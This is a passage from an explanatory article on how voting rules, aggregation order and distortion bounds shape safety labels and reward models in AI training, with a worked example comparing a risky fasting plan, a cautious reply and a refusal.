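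Combining each rater's answers first gives three "unsafe" verdicts, so the label is unsafe. Combining the votes on each question first gives a label of safe, because the raters vote 2 to 1 that each kind of harm is absent. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, because a court can reach opposite rulings depending on whether its judges vote on each legal issue or on the outcome.

DICES first combines each rater's answers into one verdict, which is "unsafe" if any answer is "yes". Adding questions can therefore only make the verdicts stricter. If a rater had a 2.5% chance of flagging each of the 16 questions, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag would be 33%, which is the share of "unsafe" verdicts in the dataset. Real flags aren't independent, because a rater may flag a harmful reply under several headings, so the true rate per question is probably higher.

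The better order depends on what the label is for. If a policy prohibits specific harms and each answer is a fallible judgment of whether one is present, it is better to combine the answers to each question first, because a harm then counts only if a second rater confirms it. If the label should record how many people find a reply unacceptable, their reasons needn't match, so it is better to combine each rater's answers first. Aroyo and colleagues publish the answers to every question alongside the overall verdicts, so a developer using DICES can use either order.

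### Comparisons and the Borda rule

The order of aggregation also matters when raters compare answers in pairs. Suppose the choices are the fasting plan, a flat refusal, and a cautious reply that explains the dangers and suggests a shorter fast under medical supervision. The ten raters rank them as follows.

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | plan | cautious reply | refusal |
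| 1 | cautious reply | plan | refusal |
| 3 | cautious reply | refusal | plan |

The plan beats the cautious reply by 6 to 4 and the refusal by 7 to 3, so a majority prefers it to either alternative. The cautious reply beats the refusal by 10 to 0. But counting individual wins puts the cautious reply first with 14, ahead of the plan with 13 and the refusal with 3.

The Borda rule ranks answers by individual wins. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that a Bradley-Terry reward model produces the same ranking if it can assign each answer any score.

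Write r(y) for the score of answer y, and σ for the logistic function that turns a difference in scores into a predicted win rate. Training minimises the sum of −P(y beats z) × ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all pairs, where P is the observed win rate. Setting the slope with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is y's average predicted win rate against the same pool of opponents, which always rises with r(y). Ranking answers by reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

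With the refusal's score set to 0, fitting the model to the ten raters' preferences gives the plan a score of about 1.66 and the cautious reply about 1.82. The fitted model predicts that 54% of raters prefer the cautious reply to the plan, but only 40% do. Each answer has only one score, so the model can match each answer's overall win rate but not the result of every pairwise comparison.

People disagree about whether this is a flaw. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing among colours, three of whom rank blue first. Red still wins under Borda, by 7 to 6 to 2, because nobody ranks it last, and the paper calls this result counterintuitive. The usual criticism of Borda is that it favours bland answers. But Halpern and colleagues point out that it favours compromise answers that no group strongly objects to. That seems reasonable in safety work, where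 the three raters who put the fasting plan last may have seen a serious danger. Under some assumptions about the raters, Borda also limits how much welfare a developer can lose.

More awkwardly, the ranking depends on which answers the developer happens to compare. The cautious reply beats the refusal by 10 to 0, so including the refusal helps the cautious reply more than it helps the plan. If refusals appeared in the comparisons half as often as the other two answers, the plan would rank first, even though no rater had changed their mind. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, because a language model asked for several answers may produce five wordings of one refusal. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but the developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

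### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. Every observed win rate then becomes 0 or 1, and an answer's average win rate becomes the share of its contests it wins by majority. Ranking by that share is Copeland's rule. The proof is the same, except that training needs a small penalty on large scores to stop the gaps between them from growing without limit. In the example, the plan wins two contests, the cautious reply one and the refusal none, so the plan comes first.

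Ratings from the same ten people therefore produce a reward model that favours either the cautious reply or the plan, depending on whether the developer discards the minority votes in each pair before training. Majority labels give the 10-to-0 result the same weight as the 6-to-4 result.

Collecting only one rating per pair has a similar effect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that training then respects majority preferences. This guarantee is weak, because the only rater for a pair counts as its majority. When the plan is compared with the cautious reply, there is a 40% chance that the rater belongs to the minority of the ten.

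Developers can also change the rule by changing the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents losses designed to reproduce Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. For the ten raters, Kemeny's rule ranks the plan first, then the cautious reply, then the refusal. That ranking contradicts seven comparisons, and swapping its first two responses would raise the count to nine.

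The usual logistic loss grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in a ranking that a rater rejects, while the Kemeny-style loss levels off at 1. If it levels off sharply, the total loss is the number of disagreements, which Kemeny's rule minimises.

The argument for the Copeland-style loss is weaker. An and colleagues prove that it orders each pair correctly when that pair is considered alone, but not that its best fit to many pairs ranks answers by Copeland score. If the loss becomes a sharp step, minimising it also minimises the number of disagreements, which is Kemeny's rule. The two rules put the same answer first whenever one answer beats every other by majority, but they can differ when majority preferences form a cycle.

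The experiments used simulated preferences over five to nine alternatives, each with its own free score. When one alternative beat each of the others by majority, the Kemeny-style loss always chose it, but the standard loss often didn't. The experiments didn't involve training a language model, so they don't show whether these losses work in practice. They do support the view in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that choosing a loss amounts to choosing a voting rule.

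### When a reward model overrules everyone

If every rater prefers one answer to another, an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit gives the preferred answer the higher score, as Borda does. Real reward models are restricted because they compute scores from features of the text, which lets them judge new answers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model which takes a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse even a unanimous preference.

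The example has two features, which could be how much practical detail an answer gives and how clearly it warns the user. Answers A, B and C have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority of raters care mostly about warnings and a little about detail, so they rank A first, then B, then C. A minority dislike detail and rank the three in reverse. The best Bradley-Terry fit scores B exactly halfway between A and C, which requires rewarding detail and giving warnings no weight.

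We now add a near-copy of each answer. The copy of C has slightly less detail than C and slightly more warning, but the change in warning is smaller. The majority prefer the copy for its warning and the minority prefer it for its lack of detail, so everyone prefers it to C. The copies are so close to the originals that they barely change the fit, which still rewards detail, so the copy scores lower than C. The published proof gives the majority equal weights on the two features, which would make them prefer C. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains a wrong value but that the result holds once it is corrected.

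Ge and colleagues show that this failure extends beyond Bradley-Terry to a wide class of convex losses, and to every rule for these models that uses only which side has the majority. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it places the answer that wins the most pairwise majority votes, among those that some weighted sum of the features could rank there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This works if each rater's own ranking also comes from such a weighted sum.

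A more flexible model doesn't necessarily prevent this failure. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that it can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. They explain that disagreement between raters limits the size of the model's weights. The weights then mostly fit common comparisons and those between very different answers, and getting a rare comparison between similar answers wrong adds little to the loss. For weighted sums, they show that unanimity holds if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the two answers in each comparison are always the same distance apart. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, but the result suggests that choosing comparisons carefully could help.

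Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each answer's score depart slightly from the weighted sum, and look for the smallest departures that make the scores agree with unanimous and majority preferences. The departures don't carry over to new answers, so their final method also adjusts the weights so that the weighted sum alone makes fewer errors. On a dataset of real human preferences, this method reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by about 16% compared with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

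All the proofs rely on specially constructed cases, so they show that a reward model can contradict a unanimous preference, but not that it often does. Unanimity is also rare in a large panel. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because an answer that is better on every principle could get a lower reward.

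### What safety datasets use

Recent safety projects often use more than one rule. *SafeAtlas-VL*, which labels images as well as text, had two OpenAI models judge each image and discarded every image on which they disagreed. This avoids having to choose between conflicting judgments, but the guard model then gets no training on the images that were hardest to label.

For requests and responses, the same team kept the disagreements. It set its five safety levels by checking how often each combination of the guard models' votes had coincided with unsafe content in two older datasets, so each model's vote counts according to its record. When people compared items two or more levels apart, they picked the higher-level item as riskier 80% of the time. For items one level apart, they did so 62% of the time, so neighbouring levels overlap considerably.

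Majority voting is also still used in testing. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) used 15 public benchmarks to test a method for restoring safety in fine-tuned models, and labelled the answers by a majority vote of three judges. The table applies several projects' rules to an item that 30% of raters flag.

| Project | What it labels | Rule | Result with 30% flags |
|---|---|---|---|
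| Aegis2.0 | safe or unsafe | majority of raters | safe |
| Aegis2.0 | harm categories of responses | any one of three models | category added |
| Han and Takahashi | model answers | majority of three judges | safe |
| *SafeAtlas-VL* | images | two models must agree | discarded if the models split |
| *SafeAtlas-VL* | requests and responses | vote pattern sets one of five levels | one of the three disputed levels |
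| DICES | chatbot replies | one "yes" decides a rater's verdict; all verdicts kept | 30% unsafe |

These projects are too few to show what is typical. For training on comparisons, Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce the ratings to majority labels and treat the dissenting ratings as noise. This amounts to using Copeland's rule, even if the developers don't call it that.

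## How much welfare a rule can lose

From the same ten rankings, Borda's rule picked the cautious reply and Copeland's rule picked the fasting plan. One way to compare the rules is by how well off people would be with each answer. Votes and rankings record which answer a person prefers but not how much that person has at stake, so a rule that uses only votes or rankings can leave people much worse off on average than they could be. Social choice theorists measure this possible loss with a quantity called distortion.

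### A vote that hides the stakes

Suppose a developer can serve an answer or withhold it, and ten raters value each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Raters | Value if served | Value if withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.64 |

A majority vote of 6 to 4 serves the answer, for an average utility of 0.30. Withholding it would have given 0.64, or 2.13 times as much. The vote counts all ten raters equally, even though the six in the majority hardly care which outcome they get and the other four care a great deal.

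A developer who sees only the 6-to-4 result can't tell whether the ratio is 2.13 or something else. Distortion is the highest ratio that could occur:

distortion of a rule = maximum of (average utility of the best answer) ÷ (average utility of the answer the rule picks)

The maximum is over all possible votes and all utilities that could have produced them. A rule with a distortion of 1 always picks the best answer, while one with a distortion of 3 always achieves at least a third of the highest possible average utility.

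For a majority vote between two outcomes, the distortion is 3 if each rater's two utilities add up to 1. At least half of the raters vote for the winner, and each of them values it at 0.5 or more, so the winner's average utility is at least 0.25. The two averages add up to 1, so the loser's is at most 0.75, and the ratio of the loser's average to the winner's is at most 0.75/0.25 = 3. This maximum is lower for larger majorities. If a share *s* of the raters votes for the winner, the ratio is at most (2 − *s*)/*s*, which is 2.33 for a 6-to-4 vote and 1.86 for the 7-to-3 vote on the fasting plan.

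Quota rules do worse by this measure. Suppose flags from 20% of raters are enough to withhold an answer. Those 20% might be almost indifferent while the other 80% value only being served. Average utility is then about 0.1 for withholding and 0.9 for serving, a ratio of 9. When the same rule wrongly serves an answer, the ratio is at most 1.5, but distortion is the larger of the two. It gives needless refusals and missed harms equal weight unless the raters' utilities already reflect the difference.

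If the utilities don't have to add up to 1, the loss has no limit. Suppose the six raters valued serving at 0.01 and withholding at 0. The average utility would be 0.006 for serving and 0.4 for withholding, a ratio of 67, and replacing 0.01 with a smaller number would raise the ratio further. Requiring utilities to add up to 1 prevents this by giving every rater the same total to distribute. That is a strong assumption for safety decisions, because it gives the same utilities of 1 and 0 to someone for whom the answer is a trivial convenience and someone whose life depends on it.

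The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If every rater valued both outcomes one point higher, withholding would still be better by 0.34, but the ratio would fall from 2.13 to 1.26. Distortion is therefore more useful for comparing rules under the same assumptions than for predicting how much harm a rule will do.

### More than two answers

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for voters who rank several candidates. If each voter's utilities for *m* candidates add up to 1, the lowest distortion a deterministic rule can achieve grows in proportion to *m*², according to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025). For rules that may choose at random, it grows with √*m*.

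Plurality, which picks the answer that the most raters rank first, achieves the *m*² rate. At least 1/*m* of the raters rank the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/*m* or more, so its average utility is at least 1/*m*². No answer can have an average utility above 1, so the ratio is at most *m*².

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) points out that Borda and Copeland's rule have no finite bound in this model. Borda rewards second places, which may be worth nothing. Suppose three answers each come first for a third of the raters, and a fourth answer comes second for everyone. If the first three answers share the remaining places evenly, each beats an average of 1.33 rivals per rater and the fourth beats 2, so Borda picks the fourth. But if each rater values only their own first choice, the fourth answer is worth nothing to anyone.

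With the ten raters' rankings, the possible losses are smaller for the fasting plan and the cautious reply, but not for the refusal. The worst case for the plan is that the six raters who ranked it first value all three answers equally, while the other four value only the cautious reply. The plan then averages 0.2 and the cautious reply 0.6, which is 3 times as much. The worst case for the cautious reply is that the six value only the plan while the other four value all three equally, which makes the plan's average 5.5 times the cautious reply's. The loss from serving the refusal has no limit, because nobody ranked it first and everyone might value it at 0. A developer who wanted the smallest worst-case loss would serve the plan, which Copeland's rule also selects.

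### Raters and answers as points in space

In 2015 Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl replaced the adding-up assumption with a geometric one. Their version, called metric distortion, treats raters and answers as points in an unknown space. The distance between a rater and an answer measures how bad the answer is for that rater, so raters rank nearer answers higher. Distortion becomes the chosen answer's average distance from the raters divided by the lowest average distance of any answer.

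Suppose two answers are 2 apart and the raters split evenly. Those who vote for the first answer might be halfway between the two, at a distance of 1 from each, while those who vote for the second are at a distance of 0 from it. The raters' average distance is then 1.5 from the first answer and 0.5 from the second, a ratio of 3. Tied votes don't show which answer is worse, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected average distance of 1, which lowers the ratio to 2.

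Plurality Veto, a rule by Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe, also achieves a ratio of 3 with any number of answers. It gives each answer one point for each rater who ranks it first. The raters then take turns removing a point from the answer they like least among those that still have points, and the last answer with points left wins. The fasting plan starts with six points, the cautious reply with four and the refusal with none. The plan's six supporters remove all of the cautious reply's points, so the plan wins.

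Randomised rules can achieve a distortion below 3. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that one such rule achieves 2.1248, close to the lower bound of 2.1126 that earlier work established for all randomised rules. They credit the main ideas of the analysis to two of OpenAI's models. The rule picks an answer by lottery, and it sets the probabilities by solving a game in which two players each choose an answer and a random voter judges between them.

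Some of these lotteries spread their probability over many answers, including ones that most people find unacceptable. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) shows that a lottery over two answers is enough to bring the distortion below 3. The improvement is minuscule in general, but substantial when many raters rank the same answer first. For the ten raters, the paper's formula gives the plan 79% of the time and the cautious reply 21%, with a distortion of at most 2.05. Always giving the plan can have a distortion as high as 2.33.

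The welfare a rule can guarantee depends on how much of the ratings the developer keeps. The table gives the lowest metric distortion a randomised rule can achieve from each kind of record, as reported by Cai and colleagues and in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026).

| What the developer keeps | Lowest distortion |
|---|---|
| Full rankings | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
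| How often each answer is the favourite of three | 2.33 |
| The share of votes in each pairwise comparison | 3 |
| Only the majority's choice in each comparison | 4 |

In this model, reducing each comparison to a majority label before training raises the best achievable guarantee from 3 to 4.

The geometric assumption fits some safety disputes badly. It implies that if one user is close to both the cautious reply and the fasting plan, any other user close to the cautious reply can't be far from the plan. But a person with an eating disorder might welcome the cautious reply and be endangered by the plan. According to *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023), a rule designed for metric costs may have very high distortion where the assumption fails.

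### What grades preserve

Grades can avoid these losses. If raters honestly report their utilities on a shared scale, the mean of the reports is the average utility, so the answer with the highest mean is the best one. In the served-or-withheld choice, the mean is 0.30 for serving the answer and 0.64 for withholding it, so the mean rule withholds it. The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so the median rule serves it and loses as much welfare as the majority vote did. The median's resistance to extreme ratings is a drawback here because those ratings are sincere.

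A safety score usually covers only half of this comparison. The fasting plan's mean of 1.5 measures the harm of serving it, but nobody asked the raters what a user would lose if the chatbot refused. To maximise welfare, a developer needs ratings of both outcomes.

Converting grades to binary labels discards more information. If grades of 2 or higher count as unsafe, an answer with three 2s and seven 0s gets the same labels as one with three 4s and seven 1s. Both get the soft label 30% unsafe and the hard label "safe", although the second has a mean harm of 1.9, about three times the first's 0.6.

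The welfare loss depends on the raters' cut-off for approval. If they approve every outcome they value at 0.5 or more, serving the answer gets six approvals and withholding it gets four. If the cut-off is 0.3, serving the answer still gets six, but all ten raters approve withholding it, so the better outcome wins.

*The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) shows how using several cut-offs limits distortion when each rater's utilities for *m* answers add up to 1. If all raters share *t* well-chosen cut-offs, a deterministic rule can keep distortion to at most 2(2*m*)^(1/*t*). The rule replaces each grade with the lowest utility it could stand for and picks the answer with the highest total. For 16 answers, the bound is 64 with one cut-off and about 4.8 with four, the number in a five-point scale. Even one shared cut-off is better in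 the worst case than a full ranking, because its bound grows with *m* rather than *m*².

Each cut-off in this scheme is a fixed multiple of the one below. The lowest is 1/(2*m*), where *m* is the number of answers. Utilities below it are too small to matter much, because the best answer's average utility must be at least 1/*m*. Above it, the rule underestimates a utility by at most a factor equal to the ratio between neighbouring cut-offs. With 16 answers and four cut-offs, that ratio is about 2.4 and the cut-offs are roughly 0.42, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.03. Evenly spaced grades, with cut-offs at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, would treat utilities of 0.01 and 0.19 as the same.

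Grades can lose their whole advantage if each rater uses the scale in their own way. Suppose every rater gives 1 to the outcome they prefer and 0 to the other. The six then favor serving and the four favor withholding, so the mean is 0.6 for serving and 0.4 for withholding. With two outcomes, averaging such grades is the same as taking a majority vote. Rescaling each rater's scores to a common range has the same effect. This is sensible if the raters differ only in how they use the scale, but it erases real differences in how much they have at stake, and the scores alone don't show which kind of difference is present.

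Developers who collect comparisons can still learn about intensity by asking whether one answer is much better or only slightly better. Many preference datasets already record this (*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, 2026). HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, uses a scale from −3 to 3. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) shows that, with two options, learning whether each voter's preference is strong or weak cuts metric distortion from 3 to 1.83. Knowing the exact strength of every preference cuts it only to 1.41. Some loss remains because strength here means how many times farther away the worse option is, which doesn't show how much one voter has at stake compared with another.

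Asking raters for a few numerical scores in addition to rankings can also reduce welfare loss. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) shows that a deterministic rule using a limited number of these scores can significantly outperform any rule that uses only rankings, including randomised ones.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

The results so far assume that people always choose the answer they prefer. Real raters sometimes choose the other one, especially when they value the two about equally, so their choices give a developer some information about how strong their preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much welfare chatbot training can lose when it uses such choices.

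The analysis assumes that every user has a private utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. A user prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ is the logistic function and β, the temperature parameter, is the same for everyone. When β is high, users choose more consistently according to their utilities. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to each user separately rather than to the whole population. The analysis also assumes an unlimited number of users, so any remaining welfare loss comes from the kind of data, not the amount.

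Suppose β is 5 in the served-or-withheld example. The six raters who slightly prefer serving choose it only 62% of the time, and the four who strongly prefer withholding almost never choose it. Serving therefore wins about 38% of comparisons, and the developer correctly withholds the answer. If β is above about 16, the six choose serving so consistently that it wins most comparisons again. As raters become more reliable, their choices give the developer less information about how much they have at stake.

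Strong preferences have too little influence on win rates because the logistic curve is steepest where two answers have equal utility and flattens as the gap grows. At β = 5, a utility advantage of 0.1 raises an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 62%. An advantage ten times as large raises it from 50% to 99%, an increase only about four times as large. If the chance rose linearly with the advantage, win rates would give the average utilities exactly, and no welfare would be lost.

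Gölz and colleagues use this to construct a case that no rule can solve. Suppose 20% of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, perhaps because only that answer is safe for them. The other 80% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With β = 5, the majority's weak preferences balance the minority's strong ones, and every answer wins half of its comparisons. The safe answer has an average utility of about 0.20 and each of the others 0.08, a ratio of 2.5, but the comparisons don't show this difference. A rule would therefore pick the safe answer only by luck, which is unlikely when there are many answers.

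In general, if each user makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/4) ÷ (σ(β) − ½),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The numerator is the slope of the curve at its steepest point, and the denominator is how far it actually rises when the gap in utility is 1.

### Nash learning and standard training

One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this minimum. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a mix of answers, one answer is drawn from each mix, and a random user picks the one they prefer. In equilibrium, no other mix beats the chosen one on average. Social choice theorists call this mix a maximal lottery.

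If one answer beats every other by majority, as the fasting plan does, the lottery always picks it. Otherwise, it divides the probability among several answers. Suppose instead that the plan beat the cautious reply with 60% of the vote, the cautious reply beat the refusal with 70%, and the refusal beat the plan with 60%. The chatbot would then give the plan half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. A developer who considers the plan dangerous is unlikely to want half of users to receive it, even though this may be a fair compromise between tastes.

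The proof of the guarantee compares the average utility of the Nash mix, N, with that of the best mix, B. Gölz and colleagues use the shape of the logistic curve to show that the Nash mix's win rate against the best mix is at most ½ + (β/4)N − (σ(β) − ½)B. In equilibrium that win rate is at least ½, so (β/4)N is at least (σ(β) − ½)B, and B/N is at most D(β).

Standard training with a reward model, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), produces a chatbot that always gives the Borda winner if nothing limits its drift from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion in that case lies between roughly β and D(β)², an upper bound that grows with β². Alipour and Goyal later lowered the upper bound to 2D(β), or about β, for large β. The table uses whichever upper bound is lower.

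| β | Picks the better answer if the gap is 0.1 | Picks the better answer if the gap is 1 | Nash learning, at most | RLHF without a drift limit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 73% | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Standard training thus loses at most about twice as much as the best possible method, and very little if raters are inconsistent enough. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for Copeland's rule, so in this model reducing each comparison to a majority label doesn't worsen the guarantee. Plurality does much worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially with β until the number of answers limits it. Under the 2006 assumptions, plurality is among the best deterministic rules, while Borda and Copeland have unbounded distortion. Which rule is best therefore depends more on what a developer assumes about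 raters than on the ratings.

### When the training data don't match the model

Real training does limit drift, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, as an example adapted from Gölz and colleagues shows. Suppose β is 10 and, in a new population, three users in 10,000 value the fasting plan at 1 and the other two responses at 0. Everyone else values the cautious reply at 1, the refusal at 0.1 and the plan at 0. The cautious reply appears in the comparison data about 22,000 times as often as either the refusal or the plan, so each of those is nearly always compared with the cautious reply.

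The plan and the refusal both lose almost all of these comparisons. The plan wins about 3.5 in 10,000, mostly because of its few enthusiasts, and the refusal wins about 2.7, so the plan gets the higher reward. This matters only if the chatbot can't learn to give the cautious reply, which has a far higher reward than either. Suppose the starting model almost never writes the cautious reply, and the drift limit keeps it from learning to. Training then moves the chatbot towards the plan, whose average utility is 0.0003, instead of the refusal, whose average utility is 0.1. In the limiting case, users' average utility is about 330 times lower than it could be.

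Nash learning avoids this failure because it compares the mixes the chatbot is allowed to use. Its distortion is at most D(β) for any starting model, drift limit or choice of comparisons.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential welfare loss to the mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the starting model gives. For a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, distortion in a representative case grows in proportion to β × B, apart from logarithmic factors, where B is a cap on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequency in the data to its frequency in the model's output. If the answers have the same distribution in both, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

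The two papers don't contradict each other, because the first left open what happens without a mismatch. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both. The practical lesson for developers is to collect comparisons between answers from the model they are about to train. Reusing comparisons of another model's answers is cheaper but risks the mismatch. The reply also weakens the case for replacing RLHF with Nash learning, since a developer who can match the data loses only a constant factor in welfare by keeping RLHF.

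### How common the worst cases are

Typical distortion can be lower than the worst-case bound. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, with no inconsistency, so β was infinite and the theory guaranteed nothing. They then compared the result of training against the best mix of coffees for each of six overlapping groups, such as people with children. For whichever group fared worst, average distortion was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with a method that could give different groups different mixes.

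In a second study, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The corresponding figures were 1.36 and 1.07. Both are far from the theoretical worst case, but the setting was mild. Everything compared, including the benchmark, had to stay fairly close to an even mix of the options, which limits how large the ratio can get. In the coffee study, serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, better than Nash learning, so the choice of coffee mattered little. The same can't be assumed of choices about self-harm or weapons.

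*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule that follows a randomly chosen person's preference on each question. In theory, this rule can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. That pattern didn't generally arise in the paper's four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the rule lost only a limited share of welfare in them.

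The evidence is weaker than it looks because the team estimated how strongly people felt from their choices between pairs of replies. By that measure, someone who always picks the cautious reply out of habit appears to have as much at stake as someone the fasting plan would seriously hurt. Nobody has yet measured distortion on safety data with a separate record of what each person stood to lose. The fasting plan could produce the pattern behind the worst case if most users found it mildly useful but it badly harmed a few with an eating disorder.

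### Whether the average is the right aim

Even a rule with no distortion only maximises average welfare. *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules* (2018) gives an example with two people and two options, where one option gives them losses of 1 and 3 and the other gives them losses of 2 each. The totals are equal, so distortion doesn't distinguish between the options, but most people would call the second one fairer.

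The best argument for the average is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences obey the usual axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so it doesn't by itself justify weighting everyone equally, as the simple average does. A critic can also reject the premise that society should treat risks as an individual would, for example because it matters who bears them.

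Maximizing average utility can leave some people worse off than if the model had not been trained. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, and found that the policy with the highest average utility left some of them worse off than choosing between the answers at random. A developer can set a minimum utility for everyone, but this lowers the average. In this study, most of that loss came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's.

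Safety raters are often not the people an answer affects. The three who gave the fasting plan a 4 may be in no danger and may be predicting harm to someone else. Their scores are then beliefs about a risk, so how strongly they feel about the answer doesn't matter. If the question is whether a ten-day fast endangers life, a developer should weight the raters by how likely they are to be right, as the jury theorem does. People who never use the chatbot but could be hurt by an answer, such as the target of a harassment campaign, have no rating to average.

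## Which rules give minority judgments weight

Maximising average welfare can still leave a small group badly off, so a developer may want to know how much weight each rule gives minority ratings. A simple test is to change the minority's scores and see whether the label changes. Suppose the three raters who gave the fasting plan a 4 had given it a 1 instead.

| Rule | With three 4s | With three 1s instead |
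|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (2 or more is unsafe) | safe | safe |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Mode | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Soft label (2 or more is unsafe) | 30% unsafe | 0% unsafe |

The majority vote and the median stay the same whether the three raters report severe harm or almost none. The mode even moves the wrong way, because when those raters lower their scores to match the three who already gave a 1, 1 becomes the most common score and the label becomes more severe.

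The mean responds only a little, because each of the ten raters can move it by at most 0.4. With three 4s, it reaches a cut-off of 2 only if the other seven scores average at least 1.14, and here they average 0.43. If everyone else gave a 0, five of the ten raters would have to give a 4, so at this cut-off the mean gives an isolated minority hardly more weight than a majority vote does.

The soft label keeps the three flags as 30%, and a model can learn to predict such shares. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on posts from the social network Gab that several people had checked for hate speech. They measured the distance between predicted and actual vote shares with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. For one of their two language models, the divergence was 0.69 with majority labels and 0.05 with soft labels.

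The minority can still lose its influence when votes are converted into shares or when the final decision is made. Muscato and colleagues convert votes with a softmax function, which exponentiates its inputs. Applied to raw vote counts, it would turn one flag from three raters into a share of 27%, but three flags from ten raters into less than 2%. Dividing the flags by the number of raters avoids this. Even if a classifier then learns the 30% perfectly, the fasting plan passes if the developer blocks only answers above 50%, just as it would have under a majority vote.

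### Setting a quota from costs

A developer can prevent that by lowering the 50% threshold. As with tilted loss, the right level depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes, but the threshold now applies to *p*, the estimated chance that an answer is harmful. If a false alarm costs *a* and a missed harm costs *m*, labelling the answer "unsafe" costs (1 − *p*)*a* on average, and labelling it "safe" costs *pm*. "Unsafe" is therefore cheaper when

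*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*).

If a missed harm is four times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is again 20%.

The share of raters who flag an answer can stand in for *p* if it matches the share of people the answer would harm. If harm is a matter of fact that raters sometimes get wrong, the developer has to work out *p* from the flags. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful and ten raters judge each one independently. Each rater wrongly flags 5% of safe answers and correctly flags a share *s* of harmful ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after *k* flags are

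(1/9) × (*s*/0.05)^*k* × ((1 − *s*)/0.95)^(10 − *k*).

If each rater catches 60% of harmful answers, two flags imply a 1.6% chance of harm and three imply 31%. With a threshold of 20%, the quota is three flags. If each rater catches only 30%, two flags imply a 26% chance of harm, so the quota falls to two. The other eight raters' failure to flag the answer is weaker evidence that it is safe when most raters would miss a harmful answer. The fasting plan, with three flags, counts as unsafe in both cases even though seven of the ten raters passed it.

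These quotas are too low if raters tend to make the same mistakes. Three raters who all judged the user's request instead of the chatbot's answer provide little more evidence than one.

### The price of letting one flag decide

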